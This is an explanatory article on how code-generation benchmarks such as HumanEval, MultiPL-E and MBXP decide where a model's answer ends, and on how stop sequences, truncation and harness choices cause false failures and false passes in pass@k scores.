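# Stopping rules and post-processing in code-generation benchmarks

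## From a model's output to a test result

A code-generation benchmark measures how well a language model writes programs. It consists of programming problems, each with unit tests, which are short checks that run the model's code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The harness is the software that prompts the model, collects and cleans its output, runs the tests and computes the score.

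A completion, the text a model generates in response to a benchmark prompt, often continues past the answer. It may contain a correct function followed by another function, a class, some test code, or an unfinished docstring. The harness therefore needs a rule for where the answer ends, so that it can stop generation there or cut the text afterwards. If the rule is wrong for a given completion, a correct answer can fail its tests and, occasionally, a wrong one can pass. Two groups that test the same model on the same problems can publish different scores just because their rules differ.

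### One problem from prompt to verdict

Many of the conventions go back to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), together with Codex, an early OpenAI code model. At the time, researchers mostly scored generated code by its textual resemblance to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued that resemblance is a poor guide because many different programs do the same job, and they found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. HumanEval therefore runs the code instead. Stray text matters more under this method, because an extra half-finished function that would barely change a resemblance score can stop a program from running.

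OpenAI distributes each problem as five fields: an identifier, the prompt, a reference solution, the test code, and the name of the function that the tests call. Problem 13 asks for the greatest common divisor of two integers. Its prompt is the opening of a Python function and consists of the signature, which names the function and its two arguments, followed by a docstring (a description at the top of a Python function) with a one-line task and two worked examples. The model has to write the body of the function.

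The reference solution does it in three lines. Suppose the model produces exactly those lines. The original harness, OpenAI's *human-eval*, takes the completion alone, without the prompt, and joins the pieces itself into one program. Shortened, and with comments to mark the joins, the program looks like this:

```python
# from the prompt
def greatest_common_divisor(a: int, b: int) -> int:
    """ (task and two examples) """
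# from the model
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
# from the test field
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(3, 7) == 1
    # (three more assertions)
# added by the harness
check(greatest_common_divisor)
```

The last line passes the finished function to `check` as the argument `candidate`. Each `assert` compares one result with the expected value and raises an error if they differ. The harness runs the whole program in a separate process under a time limit. If the program reaches its end without an error, the completion passes. Otherwise it fails. There is no partial credit, so a completion that gets three out of four answers right scores the same as one with a typo in its first line. The harness logs "passed", "timed out" or "failed", and adds Python's error message to "failed".

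The harness tests a program that contains all the text that remains in the completion after cleaning, rather than the function alone, so text after the answer can affect the result.

### How generation ends

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Generation could continue indefinitely, but in practice it ends in one of three ways.

The model can end its output by producing the end-of-sequence token, a special token that marks the end of a text. Code that ends this way is normally complete, though it may be wrong.

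The harness can use a stop sequence, a string that ends generation when it appears or marks where the output is later cut. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues used five, including `def` and `class` at the start of a new line. Python function bodies are indented under their signature, so a `def` at the left margin means that the body is over. The remaining code is usually syntactically complete, but it may lack a definition it needs. If the body calls a helper function that the model would have defined next, the stop sequence cuts off that definition.

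Generation can also end at the token limit, the maximum number of tokens for one answer. This is the ending that routinely leaves code unfinished, because the limit can fall anywhere, even in the middle of a loop or inside a bracket. An answer cut off before it is complete is lost. If the answer is already complete and the limit falls in the excess code, which is anything the entry function doesn't need to run, the harness can still recover the answer by removing the unfinished tail. Leaving the tail in place usually causes a syntax error, and Python does not run any part of a program that contains one.

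Token limits vary widely. Northeastern University's *Programming Capabilities*, a course assignment in which students build a small HumanEval harness, allows 300 new tokens. NVIDIA's *bigcode-evaluation-harness*, a packaged version of an open-source harness, allows 1,024 by default. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model, gives base models 2,048 tokens on HumanEval and fine-tuned models 32,768. The longest reference solution in HumanEval has 864 characters, so even 300 tokens is enough for most answers that contain only code. The 32,768-token limit leaves room for a model to reason at length before it writes code.

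How a completion ends depends mostly on the model's training. A base model is trained only to continue text. Codex, for example, was trained on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which came to 159 gigabytes after filtering. In a source file, a function is usually followed by another function, a class, or a few lines that run the code. Developers commonly use the end-of-sequence token in training to separate whole documents, so it rarely appears straight after a `return` statement. After completing the body of `greatest_common_divisor`, a base model is therefore most likely to continue with more code.

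Chen and colleagues used a stop list because, without it, the model goes on to write further functions or statements. Northeastern University gives its students the same warning about SmolLM2, a small open model from 2024. Extra functions are unwanted in a benchmark answer, but it would be odd to call them a mistake, since they are a perfectly good way to continue a source file.

An instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer requests, usually in a chat format. Its training examples are answers with a definite end, so it has learned to stop when the answer is done. However, chat answers often open with a sentence of explanation and wrap the code in code fences, the lines of three backticks that mark a code block in Markdown, and neither is valid Python. EvalScope, an evaluation framework, includes the instruction "Your response should only contain the code for this function"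 in its prompt, but still extracts the code from any Markdown blocks in the response. EvalPlus, a framework that extends HumanEval with many more tests, warns users about natural-language lines and incomplete extra code, and supplies a tool to remove them.

### From verdicts to a score

Models usually sample their output with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The standard metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k completions solves the problem. One could generate k completions and look whether any passes, but that gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n for each problem (they used 200), counted the c completions that passed, and computed

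pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k completions out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k holds no correct completion.

Suppose two of five completions pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. Three of the ten possible pairs consist of two failures, so pass@2 = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A simpler method uses the pass rate of 0.4 and gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64. Chen and colleagues showed that this method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because it effectively allows the same completion to be picked twice.

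At k = 1, C(n−c, 1) is n−c and C(n, 1) is n, so pass@1 = 1 − (n−c)/n = c/n, or 0.4 in the example. Pass@1 is the expected share of problems solved with one completion per problem.

Stopping rules affect this calculation only through c. If the harness wrongly fails one of the two correct completions, pass@1 drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and pass@2 from 0.7 to 0.4, while pass@5 stays at 1. A fault that affects only some completions of a problem can therefore leave the score unchanged at high k. Most current reports give pass@1, which every wrongly failed completion lowers, but they differ in how many completions they use to calculate it. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of prompt wording, uses one per problem and always picks the most likely next token. NVIDIA's default for HumanEval is 20. *No Second Run* reports an average over four as Avg@4, which is c/n with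 n = 4.

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.61 percentage points. EvalPlus's sample output for GPT-4, a model from 2023, shows a pass@1 of 0.8841, or 145 problems solved. Drawing more completions per problem allows finer differences between scores, but a problem that the harness mishandles every time still lowers the score by up to 0.61 points. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists HumanEval scores of 76.8 and 79.4 for two base models, a difference of a little over four problems. DeepSeek treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as equal, which is about half the value of one problem.

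### False failures and false passes

A harness can mark a correct answer wrong because of how it handles the output (a false failure), or mark an output right only because of that handling (a false pass).

Suppose a model's function body for Problem 13 is the single line `return euclid(a, b)`, and the model then defines `euclid` correctly below it. The program works as generated because Python looks up `euclid` only when the function runs. A harness that cuts the output at the next `def` produces a false failure, because it removes the helper function and the first test ends in an error.

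Suppose the body is `return math.gcd(a, b)` and the model never imports `math`. The program should fail, but it falsely passes if the harness adds a set of common imports to the top of every program. The score then measures the model together with the harness's repair, although a missing import may be too trivial to penalize.

The log can help identify false failures. In problem 13, for example, losing the helper function `euclid` produces a message that the name is not defined, whereas an ordinary wrong answer produces an empty message because the assertions carry no text. A false pass is logged only as "passed", the same as a real one.

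The machine running the tests can also cause correct programs to fail. OpenAI warns that this may happen when the system runs short of memory. EvalPlus counts a timeout as a failure and advises people with slow machines to allow more time. Evaluators choose their own time limits. EvalScope sets four seconds per problem, Northeastern's assignment sets five, and *No Second Run* sets fifteen.

Even when the harness works correctly, a wrong program can pass if a problem has too few tests. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, and some bugs get through. EvalPlus built HumanEval+, with about 80 times as many tests, to catch them. Its GPT-4 sample scores 88.4% on the original tests and 76.8% on the larger set. Better stopping rules would not have changed the original score, because the tests missed the bugs.

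### Where HumanEval stands in 2026

HumanEval is an old test with little left to measure in leading models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding tools, puts frontier models at or above 95% and attributes most of the remaining error to noise in the dataset, though its recent values are consensus estimates, not published scores. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports 97.4% for the best single model on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a multilingual version. About four problems separate that model from a perfect score, so a harness that mishandles two of them accounts for about half the gap.

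Developers of base models still rely on HumanEval. Besides DeepSeek's report, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores between 41.5% and 57.3% for five small base models, and *No Second Run* gives 63% to 79% for seven larger ones. Base models are the ones that keep generating text past the answer, so stopping rules matter most where HumanEval is still in regular use. One model in *No Second Run* rises from 78.81% to 95.12% after light fine-tuning, but the two scores come from different token limits and sampling settings, so the rise does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

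The 2021 tools are also still in use. *No Second Run* executes its Python programs with the same call as OpenAI's original harness. A 2026 NVIDIA release includes HumanEval, a separate HumanEval task for chat models, HumanEval+, and MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval and a similar Python benchmark into other programming languages. *UltraData-Code* (2026), a study of training data, uses MultiPL-E to compare datasets across ten languages. NVIDIA's version covers 19. In most of these, a function ends at a closing brace, so a stop list that relies on Python's indentation does not work.

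## What extra code after the answer does to the tests

Code after the answer often makes no difference to the tests, but it can break a correct answer, and sometimes the answer depends on it. *When to Stop?* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful count of how often models produce such code, based on a manual review of 2,000 completions.

### How often models write past the answer

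The five models in the study are all from 2023. Three were different sizes of CodeLlama, a base model from Meta. The others were StarCoder and Phind-CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of the largest CodeLlama. Each model completed 100 problems in each of four languages, with a limit of 300 tokens. The Python problems came from MBPP, a set of 974 short crowd-sourced tasks. The JavaScript, Go and C++ problems came from MBXP, a translation of MBPP that Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*. Three experienced programmers then marked where each completion could have ended without changing what the code does, and they agreed almost perfectly.

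Guo and colleagues describe three types of excess. Some completions keep adding functions until they reach the token limit. Others add test code. In one C++ example, Phind-CodeLlama finishes the function and then writes five lines of tests. The third type is an endless run of comments. In the printed example, CodeLlama-13B fills ten lines with repetitive comments and never writes any code, so stopping earlier would save time but could not recover an answer.

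Depending on the model and the language, between 59% and 100% of completions contained excess code. The Python results were as follows:

| Model | Completions with excess code | Completions that ran on to the limit | Average tokens generated | Average tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 100% | 100% | 300 | 51.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 100% | 100% | 300 | 41.8 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 97% | 82% | 269.8 | 52.0 |
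| StarCoder-15.5B | 98% | 53% | 202.3 | 81.3 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 59% | 4% | 120.7 | 60.7 |

Guo and colleagues conclude from Phind-CodeLlama's results that fine-tuning reduces excess code. It clearly did in Python, but in Go 99% of Phind-CodeLlama's completions still had excess code, compared with 98% for the model it came from. They also credit Phind-CodeLlama with shorter output in JavaScript, but its reported average is 184.2 tokens, compared with 158.2 for CodeLlama-34B.

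Later evidence is also mixed. In *Code Copycat Conundrum*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much 19 code models repeat themselves. One of their measures was the share of three-word sequences that duplicate an earlier one. On Python problems, this share was lower in the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-7B than in the base version (34.7% against 40.7%), but higher in the instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder-33B (35.5% against 11.5%). The prompts may be partly responsible, since they gave every model, even those tuned for chat, only a function signature and docstring.

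### Why Guo's scores hardly moved

The aim of *When to Stop?* was faster generation. Its remedy is GenGuard, a small classifier that runs alongside the model and estimates, at every token, the probability that generation should stop. The input is the model's last hidden state *h*, the vector of numbers from which the model also predicts its next token. GenGuard multiplies *h* by a trained matrix *W* and turns the result into two probabilities:

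(p_continue, p_stop) = softmax(h Wᵀ)

The matrix has fewer than 20,000 entries, and the language model itself stays unchanged. In the main experiments the threshold for stopping was 0.5.

To train the classifier, Guo and colleagues needed completions labeled with the point where the answer ends. They used a parser to find the entry function, the functions it calls, and the functions those call. They kept everything through the last line of the last of these functions and used the next line as an example of where to stop. This rule keeps helper functions defined after the entry function, which a stop list containing `def` would cut off. When the parser found no usable function, as with endless comments, ChatGPT chose where to cut. Human reviewers judged 95.7% of ChatGPT's cuts correct.

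One wrong prediction could still end generation in the middle of a name. GenGuard therefore collects its predictions over a whole line and stops only if most of them are to stop. Without this vote, StarCoder's pass@1 on MBPP dropped from 42.6% to 39.2%. GenGuard with the vote made generation 1.34 to 4.52 times as fast.

Pass@1 was identical with and without the classifier in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and language. In the other, CodeLlama-7B on Python, it fell from 41.2% to 41.0%, a difference of one problem out of 500.

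With CodeLlama-13B, 51.4% of the C++ completions (257 of 500) passed both with and without the classifier. Without it, the model generated 299.4 tokens on average under a limit of 300, and 99% of its C++ completions in the hand-checked sample ran on to the limit. A C++ program that ends in the middle of a function does not compile, so the excess code was presumably removed before the tests ran. The equal pass rates therefore don't show that excess code is harmless to scores.

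The paper does not describe how the baseline completions were cleaned, but the extra code was almost certainly removed before the tests ran. MBXP's own harness could have done this, because for JavaScript, Go and C++ it cuts the text right after the function's closing brace. If so, the experiment compared cutting the text during generation with cutting it afterwards. The results show that GenGuard rarely stops too early, but not how the extra code would have affected the tests.

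Liu and colleagues ran six DeepSeek-Coder models from 2023 on HumanEval and MBPP and removed repeated code from the output. Average pass@1 rose from 10.8% to 33.3%, and the instruction-tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model went from 8.2% to 43.5%. Starting scores this low suggest that the first round of tests included the full output. Unfinished code is probably the main reason for the failures, since 9,346 of the 10,399 repetitive outputs they had found in a preliminary analysis exceeded the token limit. Their tool also deletes repetition inside the answer, so the gain does not isolate the damage from excess code.

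### A worked example in Python

Problem 39 in HumanEval asks for a function `prime_fib(n)` that returns the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. The first is 2. Suppose a base model completes the prompt like this:

```python
# from the prompt
def prime_fib(n: int):
    """ (task and examples) """
# from the model
    a, b = 1, 2
    while True:
        if is_prime(a):
            n -= 1
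            if n == 0:
                return a
        a, b = b, a + b

def is_prime(k):              # first version, correct
    if k < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, int(k ** 0.5) + 1):
        if k % d == 0:
            return False
    return True

def is_prime(k):              # second version, wrong for 1
    for d in range(2, k):
        if k % d == 0:
            return False
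    return True

"""Find the n-th prime."""    # stray docstring

def nth_prime(n):             # unfinished
    primes = [2, 3
```

The entry function is correct, but it needs the first `is_prime`, just as the one-line answer to Problem 13 needed `euclid`. With that helper in place, all the tests pass. Python looks up such names only when a function runs. An example in the Python documentation's *Execution model* sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, and then sets `i` to 42 before calling the function, which prints 42.

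The same rule makes the second `is_prime` a problem. When Python runs a function definition, it binds the function's name to the new function, much as an assignment gives a variable a new value. By the time the tests start, `is_prime` refers to the second version, and `prime_fib` uses it. That version never checks whether `k` is below 2, so it treats 1 as prime, and `prime_fib(1)` returns 1 instead of 2. In the log, the failed assertion looks the same as one caused by a wrong algorithm. It is a false failure, since `prime_fib` and the first `is_prime`, which was written for it, are both correct. Still, a developer who pasted the whole completion into a file would get the same wrong result.

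An exact copy of `is_prime` would have changed nothing. Liu and colleagues found that whole functions are among the things models repeat most often. In one of their examples, a model writes one very similar definition of `largest_smallest_integers` after another. In Python, such repetition does little harm until the token limit cuts off the last copy.

The stray docstring has no effect because Python treats a string on its own line as a valid statement and discards its value. If the token limit had cut off the output before the closing quotes, the string would have continued into the test code that the harness adds below, causing a syntax error.

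The unfinished `nth_prime` alone makes the completion fail. Its open bracket is a syntax error, and OpenAI's harness runs the program with Python's `exec()`, which parses the whole string before running any of it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this cause of failure "Function Overflow" in *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*.

Some unfinished functions are still valid Python. If the limit had fallen one token later, after `primes = [2, 3]`, the function would have been useless but valid. A last line reading `retu` would also compile, because Python would treat it as a variable name and look it up only if something called `nth_prime`. A `def` line without a body would cause a syntax error. So when a harness tests raw output, a correct answer can pass at one token limit and fail at a slightly higher one.

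With all four additions present, the log shows only the syntax error. Removing `nth_prime` exposes the failed assertion that the second `is_prime` causes. Only a cut between the two versions of `is_prime` gives the right verdict. Cutting at the first new `def` is too early, and removing only the broken code leaves the second `is_prime` in place.

### When a later definition rescues a wrong answer

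A second definition that replaces the first can also turn a failure into a pass. Suppose the model's first `prime_fib` counts from zero and returns 3 where it should return 2, but the model then writes a second, correct `def prime_fib`. If the second version is still in the program when OpenAI's harness calls `check(prime_fib)`, the tests run on that version and the completion passes. A harness that cuts the completion at the first new `def` tests the first version instead, and the completion fails.

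When a base model writes a wrong function and then passes by redefining it correctly, the pass is best treated as false, because pass@1 is supposed to measure a single attempt. Extra attempts do not always help, because the tests use only the last definition. A model fails if it writes a correct function and then a placeholder with the same name whose body is `pass`.

The case is different when a model writes a solution and then corrects a mistake in it. A user would take the last definition, so testing the first would be unfair. Neither always testing the first definition nor always testing the last suits both cases.

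Extra code can replace a wrong helper function with a correct one in the same way. If the two versions of `is_prime` in the example were swapped, the program would pass with both present and fail if the harness kept only the first.

### Statements that run before the tests

Models also write code outside any function, usually to try out what they have just written. Python runs this code before it reaches the tests at the end.

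Most calls added after the function are harmless. For example, `print(prime_fib(5))` takes a little time but doesn't change the result. However, `print(prime_fib(0))` makes the completion fail even though the function is correct for the task, which only asks for `n` of 1 or more. The function counts down from `n` and returns when it reaches zero, so with an argument of 0 it goes straight to −1 and keeps counting down until the time limit.

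A model's own tests can also be wrong. If the completion ends with `assert prime_fib(4) == 8`, the program stops there with an error, even though the function correctly returns 13. Wen and colleagues filter out generated assertions for this reason. They also filter out calls to `input()`, which can leave the test program waiting for someone to type. OpenAI's harness raises an error on any attempt to read input, so the completion fails immediately instead of timing out.

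Assignments are harder to spot. A line such as `sum = 0` in generated test code changes what `sum` means throughout the file. According to the Python documentation, Python searches a module's own names before the built-in ones, so an entry function that relies on the built-in `sum` would try to call the number 0 instead and fail.

Some of these effects depend on how the harness starts the program. Python programmers often put trial code in a block that begins with `if __name__ == "__main__":`, which runs only when the file is the main program. A harness that saves the program to a file and runs it as a script will run this block. OpenAI's harness instead calls `exec()` with an empty set of names, so `__name__` has a different value and Python skips the block. A faulty assertion inside the block would therefore fail the completion only when the harness runs the program as a script.

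The effect of extra code also depends on how the harness defines success. OpenAI's harness requires the program to reach its end, so a stray `exit()` before the tests causes a failure. Athiwaratkun and colleagues use the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it finishes, which is zero for success by convention. If a JavaScript completion contained `process.exit(0)` after the function and that line were not removed before testing, the program would pass without running any tests. Their harness normally prevents this by cutting the text at the closing brace.

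### The same code in other languages

In Java, C++, Go and Rust, a compiler checks the program before any of it runs, so extra code that Python would accept can make the build fail. In the table, the entry function is correct, and the test code follows the completion and supplies its own `main` where the language needs one. "Passes" means that the extra code does not change the result.

| Extra code | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go | Rust |
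|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper function that the entry function calls, defined after it | needed | needed | needed | compile error unless declared earlier | needed | needed |
| New function that nothing calls | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Exact copy of a helper function | passes | passes | compile error | compile error | compile error | compile error |
| Second, wrong version with the same parameters | wrong result | wrong result | compile error | compile error | compile error | compile error |
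| Closed comment (in Python, a docstring) | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Call outside any function | runs before the tests | runs before the tests | compile error | compile error | compile error | compile error |
| Second `main` | passes | passes | compile error if it comes in a second class `Main` | compile error | compile error | compile error |
| Unused import at the top of the file | passes | passes | passes | passes | compile error | passes with a warning |
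| Unfinished function | usually a syntax error | syntax error | compile error | compile error | compile error | compile error |

C++ is the exception in the first row because it requires a name to be declared before its first use. A direct translation of the `prime_fib` example does not compile even without the excess code. The model's text begins inside the entry function, so the model cannot put `is_prime` above it and must either write the check into the function body or declare `is_prime` there before calling it. Cutting at the closing brace therefore rarely removes anything useful from a C++ completion. In the other five languages, a function can call one that appears further down, so cutting at the end of the entry function produces a false failure whenever the model has relied on this. Athiwaratkun and colleagues mention this case but leave it out of scope.

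JavaScript behaves most like Python, since a second function with the same name replaces the first. But JavaScript sets up all function declarations before it runs any statement, so a trial call placed between the two versions of `is_prime` would use the second, whereas in Python it would use the first. The replacement works only in ordinary scripts, because two top-level functions with the same name are a syntax error in a module. A second `is_prime` is also a syntax error if either version uses `const`.

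Go and Rust reject a second top-level function with the same name, whatever its parameters, but Java and C++ accept one if the parameter types differ. In Java this can change the result without causing an error. For example, if `prime_fib` passes an `int` to a helper function that takes a `long`, and the excess code adds a version that takes an `int`, the compiler selects the new version because it is the closer match. This does not happen in C++, because an ordinary function body can use only the versions declared above it.

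A model that adds test code in C++, Go or Rust is likely to write a second `main`, since programs in those languages start there. Java programs start in a `main` method inside a class, and MBXP's Java tests include a class named `Main`, so the compiler reports a duplicate if the completion contains another class of that name. A `main` method inside the answer's own class is harmless as long as the harness starts `Main` by name. Rust programmers often put tests in a module marked `#[cfg(test)]`, which an ordinary build leaves out, so complete test code in that form is harmless.

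Athiwaratkun and colleagues note that if a Java harness lets the model close the surrounding class itself, the model may first write another method. They say this "technically should not harm the evaluation" but can use up the tokens. That is true if the method has a new name, but if it repeats an earlier method's name and parameter list, the class no longer compiles. Their harness avoids both problems by cutting the output after the entry function and adding the closing brace of the class itself.

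Go does not compile a file with an unused import, so removing excess code can break a correct solution. Suppose a model writes a whole Go file that imports the printing package `fmt`, defines a correct `primeFib`, and prints a few results in `main`. The harness has to remove that `main` because the test code includes its own. If nothing else in the file uses `fmt`, the program will not compile unless the harness also removes the import.

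## Choosing stop sequences for each language

A stop list has to fit the language, the end of the prompt and the code that the harness adds after the completion. Python needs only a few short strings. The published lists for other languages follow quite different principles, and some of them truncate correct answers.

### How software matches a stop sequence

A stop sequence is text, but a model generates tokens, and token boundaries often don't line up with the start and end of the stop sequence. For example, the stop sequence `\ndef` is a line break (`\n`) followed by `def`. A tokenizer may have one token for a single line break and another for two in a row, so a `def` after a blank line becomes a different series of tokens, and a search for one fixed series would miss the other. Software therefore usually turns the tokens back into text and searches that. vLLM, an open-source program for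 running language models, rejects stop strings if the user has turned this decoding off.

A stop sequence can also end in the middle of a token. Some tokenizers have a single token for a closing brace and the line break after it. If the stop sequence is `\n}` and the model produces that token at the start of a line, the text ends in `\n}\n`. Software that checks only the end of the text then misses the stop sequence and lets the model continue.

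By default, vLLM removes the stop string from the output, though an option keeps it. Users can also specify stop tokens by ID, and vLLM keeps these in the output unless they are special tokens. While checking for stop strings, vLLM holds back the last few characters of the text in case they begin a match. The number held back is one less than the length of the longest stop string, so it is five for HumanEval's list.

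A harness can also let the model keep generating past a marker and cut the text there afterwards. Chen and colleagues stopped Codex during generation, while Northeastern University tells its students to clip the generated text. With the same markers and token limit, both methods should leave the same program. Stopping during generation saves the time the model would spend on excess code, but cutting afterwards preserves the raw output, so evaluators can try a different rule without running the model again.

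A harness that cuts the text after generation can make two mistakes. It can cut at the first marker in its list instead of the one that appears earliest in the text, and it can search the prompt along with the completion. One HumanEval prompt contains a complete function, `encode_cyclic`, followed by the opening of `decode_cyclic`, which the model must finish. A harness that joins the prompt and the completion before searching will find `\ndef` in the prompt and discard the model's answer.

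### Why HumanEval's markers start with a line break

Chen and colleagues used `\nclass`, `\ndef`, `\n#`, `\nif` and `\nprint`, with no space between the line break and the word or symbol that follows. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), a study of steering large models with small ones, uses the same five and explains that they are safe because correctly formatted code inside the function starts with an indent, so the model can still write `if` statements there, for example.

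```python
    def is_prime(k):          # indented, so no match
        return k > 1 and all(k % d for d in range(2, k))
    if is_prime(n):           # indented, so no match
        return n
if __name__ == "__main__":    # at the left margin, so generation stops
```

Without the line break, `if` would match every condition in the body, and even the variable name `diff`.

The markers don't have to be precise, because a new line of code at the left margin nearly always means that the function is over. For example, `\ndef` also matches a line that begins `default = 5`, which is harmless because such a line isn't part of the answer. But Python ignores the indentation of comments, so a model can put an unindented comment in the middle of a function, and `\n#` will cut the function off there. The lines of a multi-line string can also start at the left margin, where a marker might match them.

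Northeastern's list leaves out `\n#`, so an unindented comment can't cut a completion short. A finished comment has no effect on the tests, but an endless run of comments will continue to the token limit.

HumanEval's list also has gaps. It would catch the call `print(prime_fib(0))` from the previous section, which never finishes, and a trial block that begins with `if __name__`, but it would miss the faulty `assert prime_fib(4) == 8` and the assignment `sum = 0` unless another marker came first. It also misses imports, loops and decorators at the left margin. *Self-Infilling Code Generation* (2023), a study of models that can fill in missing code, adds `\ni`, which matches `import` as well as `if`.

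OpenAI's interface accepts only four markers, according to *Explain-then-Translate* (2023), a study of translating programs between languages. This may be why MultiPL-E's Python list has `\ndef`, `\n#`, `\nif` and `\nclass` but not `\nprint`. Leaving out one marker can change whether an answer passes. If a model writes a correct `prime_fib` with `is_prime` nested inside it, and then `print(prime_fib(0))`, the answer passes with Chen's five markers but times out with MultiPL-E's four. A harness can get around the limit by sending four markers to the interface and applying the others afterwards.

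### The lists applied to `prime_fib`

In the worked example from the previous section, the model writes a correct `prime_fib`, then a correct helper function `is_prime`, a second, faulty `is_prime`, a stray docstring and an unfinished function. The table shows where different lists of stop sequences cut this completion.

| Markers | Where the cut falls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval's five, MultiPL-E's four or Northeastern's four | before the first `is_prime` | `NameError`: `is_prime` is not defined |
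| `\nclass`, `\nif`, `\nprint` and `\n"""`, but not `\ndef` | before the stray docstring | wrong result for `prime_fib(1)` |
| none | nowhere | syntax error |

All three lists in the first row contain `\ndef`, which removes the helper function that the answer needs. Leaving out `\ndef` keeps the helper function but also keeps the faulty second version of `is_prime`. If the model had written `is_prime` only once, the list in the second row would have led to the right verdict.

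No fixed string can mark the right place to cut between the two versions of `is_prime`, because both begin with the same line. The harness would need a rule that parses the code to detect that the name is already defined.

None of these lists would have truncated the answer if the model had nested `is_prime` inside `prime_fib`, as OpenAI's reference solution does. However, the prompt contains no warning that a helper function below the answer will be cut off.

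### Markers for other languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages and designed a list of stop sequences for each language. The paper shows why these lists are needed with an example from InCoder, a 2022 code model. Given only the signature of a function called `mean`, InCoder wrote that function, then went on to write functions for the variance, the standard deviation and several other things, and it could have continued up to its maximum of 2,048 tokens.

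Some stop-sequence lists match the end of the function, and others match the start of whatever comes next. For the languages below, MBXP, the multilingual benchmark by Athiwaratkun and colleagues, always matches the end of the function.

| Language | Markers in MultiPL-E (2022) | Rule in MBXP |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | `\n}` | cut after the function's closing brace |
| Java | closing brace on its own line, indented like the method | cut after the method's closing brace, then add `\n}` to close the class |
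| Go | `\nfunc `, `struct`, `\n// ` | cut after the function's closing brace |
| JavaScript | include `\nfunction `, `\n/*` and `\nconsole.log` | cut after the function's closing brace |
| Ruby | `\nclass`, `\ndef`, `\n#`, `\n\n` | cut at `end` |

MBXP treats TypeScript, Kotlin, PHP and Rust like C++, and C# like Java. In Java and C#, every function has to be inside a class, and the prompt opens that class, so the harness has to account for two braces.

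Both benchmarks use the closing brace in C++, but they disagree about who supplies it. MBXP keeps the brace that the model wrote. MultiPL-E drops it along with the stop sequence and puts a new one at the start of the test code, as the C++ problems in *Bud Eval Datasets*, a collection that includes a copy of MultiPL-E, show. For the greatest common divisor, the assembled program looks roughly like this:

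```cpp
// from the prompt
long greatest_common_divisor(long a, long b) {
// from the model, up to the stop sequence "\n}"
    while (b) { long t = a % b; a = b; b = t; }
    return a;
// from the test code
}
int main() {
    auto candidate = greatest_common_divisor;
    assert(candidate(3, 7) == 1);
    // (three more assertions)
}
```

If an evaluator runs MultiPL-E with vLLM's option to keep the stop string, every C++ answer that ends at that string has an extra brace and doesn't compile. This mistake is easy to notice because the score drops to about zero.

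A subtler problem arises when the model closes the function on the same line as its last statement, as in `return a; }`. The marker doesn't match because the brace doesn't follow a line break. If the model then produces its end-of-sequence token, the test code adds a second brace and a correct answer fails to compile. If the model instead writes another function, the marker matches at the end of that function, the test code's brace closes it, and the program compiles.

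End markers also depend on correct indentation. MultiPL-E's Java prompts indent the method by four spaces, so the body is normally indented by eight, and the closing brace of a loop inside it doesn't match the end marker. But if the model indents the body by only four spaces, the closing brace of the first loop looks like the end of the method. The harness cuts there and loses the rest of the answer. Counting opening and closing braces would avoid this, as long as the count ignores braces in strings and comments.

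In the Go list, `struct` is meant to mark the start of the next item, but it has no line break in front of it, so it matches anywhere. Go has no built-in set type, so programmers often use a map with empty values, written `map[string]struct{}`. An answer that does this stops mid-line and can't compile. A line break followed by `type`, the keyword that normally introduces a named struct in Go, would have been a safe marker.

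The lists for Ruby, Perl and D include `\n\n`, which matches an empty line. This marker works well for short functions, because programmers usually leave an empty line after a function. Many also leave one between the steps of a longer function, in which case the harness cuts a correct Ruby answer before its final `end`, causing a syntax error. This is more likely when an answer is long and carefully laid out, so the marker may lower scores most on the harder problems. MBXP's rule avoids this problem, but `end` also closes loops and conditions in Ruby, so the harness has to find the one that closes the function.

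The JavaScript list can miss excess code. Programmers often define a function as `const isPrime = (k) => ...`, which matches none of the three markers in the table.

MultiPL-E's 2022 lists each have at most four stop sequences, the maximum that OpenAI's interface accepts. In the newer copy in *Bud Eval Datasets*, each problem has its own list of one to seven. Two evaluations that both name MultiPL-E may therefore have used different stop sequences.

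### End markers in the prompt's own format

DS-1000 is a set of 1,000 Python data science problems taken from Stack Overflow. The answers are usually a few lines of a larger program, not the body of a function, and these lines start at the left margin. HumanEval's markers would therefore cut some answers short. For example, an answer whose second line is an `if` statement would lose everything from that line on.

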